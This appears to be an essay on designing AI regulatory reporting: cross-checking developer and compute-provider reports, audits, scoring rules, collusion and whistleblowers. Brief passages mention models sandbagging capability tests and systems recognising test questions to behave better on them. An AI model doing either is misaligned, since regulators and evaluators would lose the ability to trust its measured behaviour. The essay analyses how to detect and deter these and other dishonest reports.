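Suppose 50 companies file reports and 5% of them are lying, which is 2.5 companies on average. The comparison flags 80% of the liars and 10% of the honest companies:

| | Companies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Honest | 47.5 | 4.75 |
| Total | 50 | 6.75 |

Of the 6.75 flagged companies, 2.0 are lying, or about 30%. If each flag brought an automatic fine of €167 million, honest companies would pay a total of roughly €790 million per round and liars about €330 million.

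If the regulator audits the flagged companies before fining any, with a 50% chance of proving each lie and a 2% chance of wrongly blaming each honest company, it would fine an average of 1.0 liars and about 0.1 honest companies. About 91% of the fines would go to liars. This would take about seven audits, and one flagged liar would escape a fine.

A wider tolerance would mean fewer audits, but more liars would escape detection. If the regulator flagged only 2% of honest companies and 50% of liars, about 57% of the flags would be correct, but the chance of catching and proving a lie would drop from 40% to 25%. The minimum fine needed to deter a lie worth €50 million would then rise from €125 million to €200 million. Audits are probably the cheaper way to deal with false alarms as long as only a few dozen companies report.

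### Using one report to test the other

Economists have found ways to get the truth, without an audit, from people who know more than the person asking. The results are strong in theory, but their assumptions fit AI reporting rather badly.

In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean (1988) study the sale of a single item to bidders who know something about each other that the seller doesn't. They show that, under certain conditions, the seller can expect to earn as much as if it knew what each bidder was willing to pay. It does this with bets whose outcome for one bidder depends on what the others report.

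A regulator could make a similar bet with a developer. Suppose the provider's records indicate a run above the threshold 90% of the time when the developer is above it, and 20% of the time when it isn't. A developer that declares itself below the threshold must pay €60 million if the provider reports "above", and receives €15 million if the provider reports "below".

- An honest developer expects 0.8 × €15 million − 0.2 × €60 million = 0.
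- A lying developer expects 0.1 × €15 million − 0.9 × €60 million = −€52.5 million, which is more than the €50 million it gains from the lie.

So honesty is the better choice without anyone having to prove anything, but an honest developer still has to pay €60 million one time in five. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, notes an earlier result by Robert that full extraction fails when bidders can lose only a limited amount, or when they dislike risk. A start-up with €30 million in the bank couldn't pay €60 million, and a larger company may not want to risk it.

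The bet also needs the two reports to be closely related. If the provider's records showed "above" 30% of the time for a developer above the threshold, instead of 90%, the €60 million payment would have to rise to €400 million. The regulator would also need to know these percentages, but it has no past reports to estimate them from.

Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, dispute the claim that a seller can nearly always use such bets to extract the bidders' full surplus. The method relies on each bidder's beliefs about the others revealing the bidder's own preferences. When they allow for beliefs that don't reveal preferences, and for mixtures of the possible situations, full extraction typically fails. Two developers might expect the same report from their provider but gain very different amounts from lying, and no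 bet on the provider's report could tell them apart. This matters less to a regulator than to a seller, because the regulator doesn't need to take every euro of the gain. It could make the bet large enough to deter whichever developer gains most from lying, although that would also increase the risk for honest developers.

John Moore and Rafael Repullo took a different approach in their 1988 paper *Subgame Perfect Implementation*. They showed that a game played in stages can make the truth the only equilibrium outcome in a wide range of situations, as long as the parties themselves all know the facts. For compute, it might go like this:

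1. The developer declares that its run is below the threshold.
2. The provider accepts the declaration or challenges it.
3. If the provider challenges it, the developer pays a fine. It then chooses between opening its job records to an auditor and taking on the duties that apply above the threshold.
4. If the developer takes on the duties, the provider gets a reward. If the developer opens its records, the provider pays a fine too.

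If challenged, a developer below the threshold would open its records, while one that had lied about being below it would accept the duties instead. The provider can predict this, so it challenges only false reports. The developer expects a false report to be challenged, so it tells the truth. An agreement between them to lie would fail because the provider would earn more by challenging the report.

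The scheme depends on the provider knowing the true figure. A provider knows the chip-hours but often has to guess the utilisation, and if it thinks its estimate could be wrong, it may keep quiet to avoid the fine. A mistaken challenge would also cost an honest developer money. The scheme should therefore work better for chip-hours than for FLOP.

With peer prediction, the regulator scores each report by how well it predicts somebody else's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) developed the method for things like product reviews, where nobody can look up the right answer. The method uses a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they state the probability they really believe. The paper proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that each person does best by being honest if everyone else is honest.

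In the compute example, declaring "above" amounts to predicting a 90% chance that the provider will also report "above", and declaring "below" amounts to predicting 20%. One possible score is 1 minus the square of the prediction error, which gives the developer these average scores:

| Situation | Developer declares "below" | Developer declares "above" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly below, honest provider | 0.84 | 0.35 |
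| Truly above, honest provider | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Provider always reports "below" | 0.96 | 0.19 |

If the provider is honest, telling the truth scores 0.49 points more than lying. To outweigh a €50 million gain from lying, each point would have to be worth more than €102 million. Someone reviewing a toaster usually has far less to gain from lying, so a small payment may be enough.

The last row of the table is more worrying. If the provider always reports "below", the developer's best reply is to do the same, and it then scores higher than it ever could by telling the truth. If the regulator scores the provider in the same way, both companies can settle on reporting "below" without checking their records. Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that companies will choose it.

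### Which reports should the regulator audit?

Das and colleagues deal with this problem. In their model, a regulator announces how often it will audit each kind of report, and the companies then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the regulator. Assuming the worst equilibrium is a sensible way to judge a rule when the companies talk to each other.

Their results show how a small audit budget can fail. Suppose 40 developers report, 20 of them are below the threshold, and declaring "below" is worth €50 million to a developer. An audit always exposes a lie and leads to a €200 million fine, and the regulator can afford 10 audits. If only the 20 developers below the threshold say so, the regulator can audit half of the "below" reports, and a liar would expect to pay about €100 million. If all 40 declare "below", the regulator can audit only a quarter of them, and each liar expects to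 pay €50 million, no more than it gains. Everybody telling the truth and everybody claiming to be below the threshold are therefore both equilibria, and the regulator would need more than 10 audits to rule out the second.

Companies can switch abruptly from lying to telling the truth as audits become more likely. In one of the paper's examples, everyone lies if the chance of an audit is below 25% and tells the truth if it is above 25%. At exactly 25%, any mixture of the two is possible, so a regulator should do a few more audits than the calculated minimum. Doubling the fine lets the regulator halve the audit rate without changing what companies do.

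However, the model assumes that audits are always right and that there are too many companies for any one of them to affect the totals. Das and colleagues leave unreliable audits and small groups of companies for future work, and there are only a few large AI developers.

For capability claims, it makes sense to audit the boldest ones most often. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, imagine a home exam in which students report their own scores, from 0 to 1, and the teacher can call some of them in to repeat it. Everyone who claims no more than a cut-off c gets c without a check. The teacher checks a higher claim r with probability

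(r − c) / (r + x),

where x is the largest penalty below a grade of zero. If the cut-off is 0.6 and the worst penalty is a zero, the teacher checks a claim of 0.8 a quarter of the time and a claim of 0.9 a third of the time. A student who falsely claims 0.9 keeps that grade two-thirds of the time and otherwise gets nothing, which averages 0.6. They could have had that by claiming nothing special. Honest students never lose anything, whatever the others do, and no rule with the same guarantees can improve on this trade-off between checks and overly generous grades. With real score data from an American college admission test, checking 20% of students would keep the average excess below 5% of the grade.

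This works because a repeated exam shows the student's exact score. A model's score varies from one test to the next, so an honest developer could claim 80%, score 77% and lose everything. Meir and colleagues therefore replace the all-or-nothing penalty with a scoring rule. In the simplest version, the teacher checks a claim r with probability r. An unchecked student gets r + 0.25, and a student who scores s when checked gets 2s − 0.75. A student whose true average is 0.8 can expect 0.89 by claiming 0.8 and 0.88 by claiming 0.9, so exaggerating slightly lowers the expected grade, and the teacher never has to decide who was lying. But the honest student's expected grade is well above 0.8, and if students' abilities are spread evenly, the teacher has to check half of them.

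A regulator could use this check for claims that a model is good at something, because the developer then wants the model to do well. It wouldn't work for claims that a model is bad at something dangerous, because if the model sandbags (deliberately underperforms), the check would confirm the false report.

### What deployers say about use

A deployer might report that its chatbot gives medical advice in 5% of conversations when the real figure is 20%. If auditors choose their test questions to match the declared mix, the chatbot will look safer than it is. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a cross-party check that compares the declared mix with real traffic in the logs of cloud companies and app platforms. The deployer's penalty is based on a proper scoring rule, so it is larger the further the declared mix is from the real one.

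The penalty grows with the square of the error. Suppose passing the audit is worth €50 million and the regulator multiplies the score by €500 million. Declaring 5% instead of 20% would add €22.5 million to the expected penalty, but declaring 19% would add only €100,000. A small misstatement is therefore almost always profitable, and deVadoss proves that no finite penalty can remove it entirely when the mix affects the chance of passing. The penalty does limit how much risk a false declaration can hide.

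In simulations of 500 invented deployers, a penalty this large made honesty the best choice for 88% of them, compared with 2% when there was no penalty. The chance that a deployer whose system failed too often would pass anyway fell from about 46% to 0.2%. However, the formula also charges honest deployers, because even their average score is above zero. In the medical example, this would cost an honest deployer €160 million. The regulator would have to refund that amount, which it could calculate from the logs.

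Drawing tests from real traffic also makes it harder for a system to recognise test questions and behave better on them. deVadoss suggests that the auditor secretly choose which real requests to examine and publish a coded commitment to that choice in advance, so that neither side can change or exploit it. In one simulation, a system failed 6% of the time when the limit was 5%. If it recognised every test question and made 60% fewer mistakes on them, it passed an ordinary audit 74% of the time, but it passed an audit of secretly chosen requests only 0.2% of the time. Someone independent of the deployer has to judge the answers, or the deployer can mark failures as successes.

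A company that knows its system breaks the rules might also stay out of the market if the rules lead it to expect a loss from entering. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), companies pay an entry fee for a licence whose value depends on how their system performs in tests. The scheme is meant to let compliant companies earn back more than the fee on average and to make the others expect a loss. Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if every mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant and the set of non-compliant systems includes its boundary.

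Checklists often fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires scores of at least 70% on both coding and law. One model scores 95% on coding and 55% on law, and another scores 55% and 95%. Neither model complies, but a company that sends half of all requests to each, at random, will average 75% on both subjects. A licence designed to exclude this company will also exclude an honest company whose single model scores 75% on both, because their test results look the same. The host's logs would record which model answered each request, so a second report based on them could help the regulator tell the two companies apart.

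### A rule in nine steps

These results support a rule that relies on audits and uses the more sophisticated mechanisms only where they are easy to implement. For training compute, the rule could work as follows.

1. **Common definitions.** The regulator says which work counts, and asks for chip-hours by type of chip, for the same dates and with one reference number for each large run. It also says how to convert the hours to FLOP.
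2. **Separate reports.** The developer and every compute provider it used report directly to the regulator, without seeing each other's figures. The provider sends its billing records, and the developer sends an itemised account of what it did with the hours. The regulator reveals no totals until it has both.
3. **Published tolerances.** Before it compares anything, the regulator sets a tolerance of a few percent for chip-hours and a wider one for FLOP estimates. Developers that declare a figure just below the threshold must include their job records.
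4. **Free corrections, up to a point.** A company can correct its report without penalty until the regulator tells it about a mismatch. After that, it has to explain the difference with evidence. If corrections stayed free, a developer could lie every time and own up only when the regulator noticed.
5. **Audits.** The regulator audits every large mismatch that the companies can't explain, every missing report, and a random sample of reports that match. It sets aside enough money to keep the audit rate high even if everyone claims to be below the threshold.
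6. **A finding about each company.** The auditors examine the original records of both companies and decide separately whether each report was accurate, honestly mistaken, careless or deliberately false. They can also conclude that they don't know, in which case nobody pays.
7. **The penalty.** A company that filed a deliberately false report loses its gain, as far as the regulator can recover it, and pays a fine of at least G × (1 − d) / d, where d is the chance of catching and proving such a lie. Careless companies pay less. If the legal maximum is too low, the regulator has to raise d, or the law has to allow something else that hurts, such as suspending sales of the model.
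8. **The reward.** A provider whose accurate report exposed the lie gets a share of the fine. One that knowingly made a false accusation pays a fine itself.
9. **Appeal.** The company can see the evidence against it, with other customers' details removed, and can ask a second auditor to repeat the calculation. A body that had no part in the first decision hears the appeal, and the regulator holds the fine and any reward in a separate account until it rules.

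## When does agreement between the parties prove nothing?

Matching reports prove nothing if they would have matched whether or not the claim was true. This happens when one company copies the other, when both have the same owner, or when one pays the other to file the same false figure. Sometimes there is no second report, because no outside company could observe the fact or because the one that did depends on the developer. Rewards for accurate reports and fines for inaccurate ones work best when the second company has its own records and is free to contradict the first.

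### Copied documentation

A hospital that copies a chatbot developer's compute figure and test scores into its own report gives the regulator no new evidence. The hospital may have little choice, though. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes that buyers can't see how a model was trained, so they often judge it by its documentation and performance.

A few copied reports can spoil the rest. In the first example of a match between two reports, 10% of declarations were false, and an independent report was 19 times as likely to match an honest declaration as a false one. A copied report always matches. If a share c of the reports are copies and the regulator can't tell which, the ratio drops to

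(c + 0.95(1 − c)) / (c + 0.05(1 − c)).

| Share of reports that are copies | Strength of a match | Chance that a matched declaration is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 5.6% |
| All | 1 | 10% |

The regulator's best response is to ask each company how it got its figures. The reporting form could require companies to mark every figure as measured, calculated or repeated, and to attach the raw results of any test. The regulator would then ignore the repeated figures when weighing the evidence. It could also look for scores that match too closely. If two companies test a model on different sets of 500 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 80%, they will get exactly the same score only about 3% of the time. One exact match could be luck, but if 20 deployers all report the developer's exact score, most of them probably copied it.

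Even a deployer that reruns the test can repeat the developer's mistake. If the model's training data included the answers, both companies will get the same high score and overestimate how well the model does on new tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 developers it scored adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. To detect this problem, a regulator needs some tasks that the developer has never seen.

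### How little developers disclose about compute

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 kinds of information that they could publish, nine of them about compute. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, and training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The researchers also made several criteria stricter, so the fall isn't entirely due to companies publishing less. This edition was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

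AI21 Labs is a clearer example of lost information. In 2024, it disclosed 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. If it used Nvidia's A100 chips, which draw up to 400 watts each, that energy could have powered at most 1.6 to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP of 16-bit computation. The chips would then have run at 28–37% of their peak speed, which is normal. By 2025, AI21 no longer disclosed either figure, although its overall score of 66 was one of the three highest. Because both figures came from AI21, outsiders could use them only to check whether its account was consistent, and now they can't do even that.

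According to Stanford University (2025), the whole industry is opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects on society. Each of these topics connects developers to other companies in the supply chain. The public therefore knows least about some of the facts that a second company might have records of.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer might train a model in its own data centre and use it for six months to write code and run experiments before releasing it. During that time, there is no cloud invoice, outside host or customer. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators can learn about a released model from user reports, outside research and press coverage, but get no such signals about an internal one. The internal version may also be riskier, because companies often use "helpful-only"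 versions that comply with any request and may let a model read private code or start training runs.

Kwon and Casper compared the rules in the EU, California and New York with a proposed US federal law, as they stood in January 2026. California and New York require quarterly summaries about internal use, but neither defines "extensively", which helps determine when the duty applies. Neither state can independently verify the summaries. The federal bill would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Internal models can also change continuously, with no release to mark a new version, so two honest reports a month apart may describe different models.

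Chip sales give the regulator an outside estimate of the most compute a developer could have used, but this limit is very loose. A developer that owns 100,000 H100 chips could perform up to 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP a year at full 16-bit speed, enough for 31 training runs at California's threshold. The sales records can't show whether it did one such run or none.

Without a second report, no mismatch can trigger an audit, so the regulator has to rely on random audits. In the earlier example, a lie is worth €50 million to the developer, the fine is €200 million, and audits prove half the lies. The regulator would have to audit more than half of the developer's declarations to deter lying, because auditing exactly half would make the expected fine 0.5 × 0.5 × €200 million, or €50 million, which only equals the gain. That is expensive but possible when only a few developers own data centres large enough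 to matter. Employees and monitoring equipment can also provide evidence from inside the company.

### Shared owners and close partners

SpaceX owns both Cursor and the hardware on which Cursor planned to train its next model. If Cursor and SpaceX report the same number of chip-hours, a regulator should treat the two reports as one.

Partnerships are harder to judge because a provider that owns part of a developer shares in whatever the developer gains by lying. Heim and colleagues mention OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon and Google. When they wrote in 2024, US and UK competition authorities were already examining such relationships, though not for false reports.

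Even a small stake can be enough to keep a provider quiet. Suppose it owns a share s of the developer in the same example. If the provider reports the true figure, the regulator proves the lie 30% of the time, which costs the developer €60 million on average. The provider can expect a reward of €3 million. If it repeats the false figure instead, and the regulator never audits matching reports, neither company pays anything. The provider does better by staying quiet when

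60s > 3, or s > 5%.

If the regulator audits 5% of matching reports, each company faces an average fine of €5 million for a shared lie. The provider then profits from staying silent only if its stake is above about 15%.

Revenue can have the same effect as ownership. If a provider earns €200 million in profit from one developer, and contradicting that developer carries a 5% chance of losing the contract, honesty costs the provider €10 million on average, more than three times the expected reward.

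An independence rule would require companies to declare the shares, loans, board seats and major contracts that connect them. The European Commission already considers an outside expert's recent contracts with a developer, and it could ask similar questions about compute providers. When the ties are too close, the regulator should count the two reports as one and look for another source, such as the company that supplies electricity to the data centre. A strict rule might leave hardly any independent providers for the largest developers, but it would at least stop the regulator from relying too heavily on matching reports.

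### Paying for a matching report

Two unrelated companies can create a shared interest with a side payment. Suppose the developer pays its provider an amount t to file the same false figure. The lie earns the developer G, the chance that the regulator proves a matching lie is q, and the fines are F_D for the developer and F_P for the provider. The developer gains from the deal if

G − qF_D − t > 0,

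and the provider gains if

t − qF_P > 0.

A payment that satisfies both exists whenever

G > q(F_D + F_P).

Both companies can therefore profit from the deal whenever their joint gain exceeds their joint expected fine. How the law divides a given total fine between them doesn't matter, because they can adjust the payment. But if the law fines only the developer, as Article 101 of the EU's AI Act does, the total is smaller and the deal is easier to make.

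With a 2.5% chance of proof and fines of €200 million each, the developer and the provider each face an expected fine of €5 million. Their joint expected fine of €10 million is far below the €50 million gain. The provider also gives up an expected reward of €3 million, so it needs at least €8 million to take part. The developer would pay up to €45 million. In a contract for 100 million chip-hours, €8 million is 8 cents an hour, which an auditor could easily miss.

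To deter these deals with fines alone, the regulator would have to prove more than 12.5% of matching lies. If auditing a false report proves the lie half the time, the regulator would have to audit just over a quarter of matching reports. In the earlier example with 50 companies, about 43 reports matched, so the regulator would need about 11 audits on top of the seven for mismatches, which is a lot of work but not impossible.

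Jean Tirole analysed this kind of deal in his 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. In his model, an employer hires a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of how productive the worker could be, and can hide it but not forge it. The worker may pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent this, the employer must offer the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it. In AI regulation, the regulator is the employer, the compute provider is the supervisor, and the provider's billing records are the evidence.

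In the compute example, the regulator audits so few matching reports that the expected reward would have to exceed €40 million to stop the side payment. Because the provider wins the reward only 30% of the time, the reward would have to be about €133 million. But any reward above about €33 million would make it profitable for the companies to stage a lie and expose it. They would gain €50 million from the lie and lose an average of €60 million to the fine, and the expected reward would more than cover the €10 million difference. The reward can help only if the regulator also audits matching reports.

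Tirole's model also suggests giving the worker less reason to hide information. Legal duties that all begin at 10^25 FLOP make even a slight understatement of compute valuable. If the duties increased gradually with compute, a developer near the threshold would gain much less from a false figure and have less to offer its provider for confirming it.

*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, 2000) studies groups whose members collude while keeping some information from each other. It shows that collusion limits what a regulator can achieve with bets on other people's reports, such as Crémer and McLean's bets. In the earlier version of that bet, a developer that declared itself below the threshold received €15 million if its provider agreed. If the two companies collude, this payment raises the value of a false declaration from €50 million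 to €65 million.

However, secrets can also make it harder for the companies to agree on a price. Suppose the provider knows only that the lie is equally likely to be worth €50 million or €20 million to the developer. After allowing for the expected fine, the developer would pay up to €45 million or €15 million, respectively. The provider would join in for €8 million, but it makes more on average by demanding nearly €45 million, even though this loses the deal half the time. So some lies that would have benefited both companies are never told. Long-standing partners know more about each other's business, so this probably hinders them less.

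### Deployers that need their supplier

An insurer that runs its claims system on one developer's model may notice that the model performs worse than documented. Switching to another model would cost €2 million. If a complaint carries a 10% chance that the developer will end the contract, the expected cost of complaining is €200,000, and the insurer gets nothing if the regulator fines the developer. The insurer may sensibly decide to work around the fault and keep quiet.

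An absence of complaints is weak evidence that a product works as described. Suppose 20 deployers use a faulty model, and each has a 50% chance of noticing the fault and a 10% chance of reporting it if they do. The chance that nobody complains is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Routine reports would help more than a complaints form. If every deployer had to file the results of the same test twice a year, the insurer could report a low score without singling itself out. The regulator should keep the deployers' names from the developer for as long as possible and ban retaliation against companies that report a problem. The regulator may still have to reveal the source in a dispute, and the developer may recognise a customer from an unusual test result. A deployer that can easily switch to another supplier has less to fear from retaliation.

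### Why regulating only the downstream company can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how putting duties only on deployers, who are closest to the harm, can make a product less safe. In the paper's simplest model, a developer brings an AI system to some level of safety, and a downstream company then raises that level further. Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive. The companies share revenue equal to the final level of safety.

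If they share it equally, the model gives these results, in arbitrary units:

| Legal minimum for safety | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, for the downstream company only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the downstream company | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

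Without regulation, the developer contributes to safety because a safer product earns more. Once the law requires the downstream company to reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing and leave all the safety work to that company. The downstream company still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in the market. The final product is slightly less safe than it would have been without the rule.

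This happens only when the minimum is below the level the companies would have reached anyway. Suitable minimums for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off, as in the last row, because each can then rely on the other to meet its minimum.

The result also depends on how the market works. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring in a model with several competing downstream companies, where a legal minimum for those companies never reduces the developer's investment in safety. The developer invests before it negotiates its fees, and a safer AI model lets it charge more. But Tsoy's analysis covers ordinary errors rather than catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement.

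Neither model includes false reports, so neither can show that a reporting duty on deployers would make developers less honest. A similar problem could still arise with capability tests if developers ran fewer of their own, knowing that deployers had to test the product anyway. The argument is weaker for training compute, because no deployer can measure it for the developer. It is therefore sensible to require both the developer and the deployer to report what each can observe.

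### Trade secrets and confidential matching

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything that a regulator might want to compare. Suppose a competitor knows that a model has 100 billion active parameters and that training it took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The competitor can divide the compute by six times the number of parameters to find that the developer used about 20 trillion training tokens. The competitor would otherwise have to run its own experiments to learn how much data is worth using. Detailed job records could reveal more, including which ideas failed.

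This is a strong argument against publication but a weaker one against confidential reports to a regulator, because Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers can estimate large workloads without reading a customer's code or data. Some companies could probably publish more too, since IBM scored 95 on the transparency index. But companies that sell mainly to other businesses tend to score higher, so IBM's choices may not suit a developer with different customers and competitors.

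Under confidential matching, both companies file directly with the regulator, which tells them only whether their figures agree. A company that can keep changing its report can use those answers to work out the other's figure. If that figure lies between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP and the tolerance is a factor of 1.4, seven well-chosen attempts are enough to find it to within that factor. The regulator should therefore accept one final report from each company before it gives any answer.

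A regulator can also leak secrets, and its staff may later work for a competitor. It should routinely collect chip-hour figures but look at detailed job records only during an audit, preferably on the developer's premises.

Confidentiality also prevents the public from telling whether the regulator is doing its job. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York ask for confidential summaries of risk, not the underlying test data. With so little to compare, even a diligent regulator might miss a false statement. The regulator could publish how many reports it compared, how many didn't match and how many it audited, without revealing any company's figures.

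### Records that a company can't rewrite later

A developer can commit to its records without handing them over. It sends the regulator a signed hash of each record, and the regulator can later use the hash to check that nobody has changed the record.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a more demanding version for agreements between rival countries. Devices attached to a data centre's network would record what the chips were doing and send out only signed hashes. The owner would keep the records. Inspectors could later choose a random sample to be analysed in a secure room on site, and only the answer that both sides had agreed to disclose would leave the room. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cooperate to cheat.

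The devices matter because a developer that writes its own records can commit to false ones, just as it can sign a false figure. If the developer and its provider collude from the start, they can commit to the same false figures. Commitments are more useful against companies that agree on a story only after an investigation begins.

The regulator is more likely to find a large hidden training run if it samples by chip-hour rather than by job record. Suppose a developer has 10,000 job records and labels one of them "experiments" to hide a training run that used 40% of the chip-hours. If the regulator opens 300 records at random, it has a 3% chance of seeing that record. If it instead picks ten chip-hours at random and opens the corresponding records, the chance is 99%.

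Cankaya's system is still a draft. The aim is to build it from existing components for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. It also needs guards, physical inspections and an agreed way to tell cheating from a technical fault. These requirements may be reasonable for a treaty, but they would be a lot to ask of every company that rents a few hundred chips.

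### Whistleblowers

Employees can report a lie even when their companies agree to tell it. Suppose 30 people at the two companies know about a false report, and each has a 2% chance of telling the regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one comes forward is

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%.

If the regulator proves the lie in half of those cases, the overall chance of proof is about 23%, well above the 12.5% needed to make the side payment unprofitable. If only five people know, the chance drops to about 5%, which is too low. A large training run involves many people, but perhaps only a few of them see what the company tells the regulator. The regulator could improve the odds by requiring the company to show its report to the engineers who ran the training.

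Whistleblowers are especially valuable for models that a company uses only internally, because there may be no other witnesses. Kwon and Casper found that California's law protected certain employees who report problems, while New York's had no such protection as of January 2026. Protection should also cover staff at compute providers, who may be the only people outside the developer to have seen the original bill.
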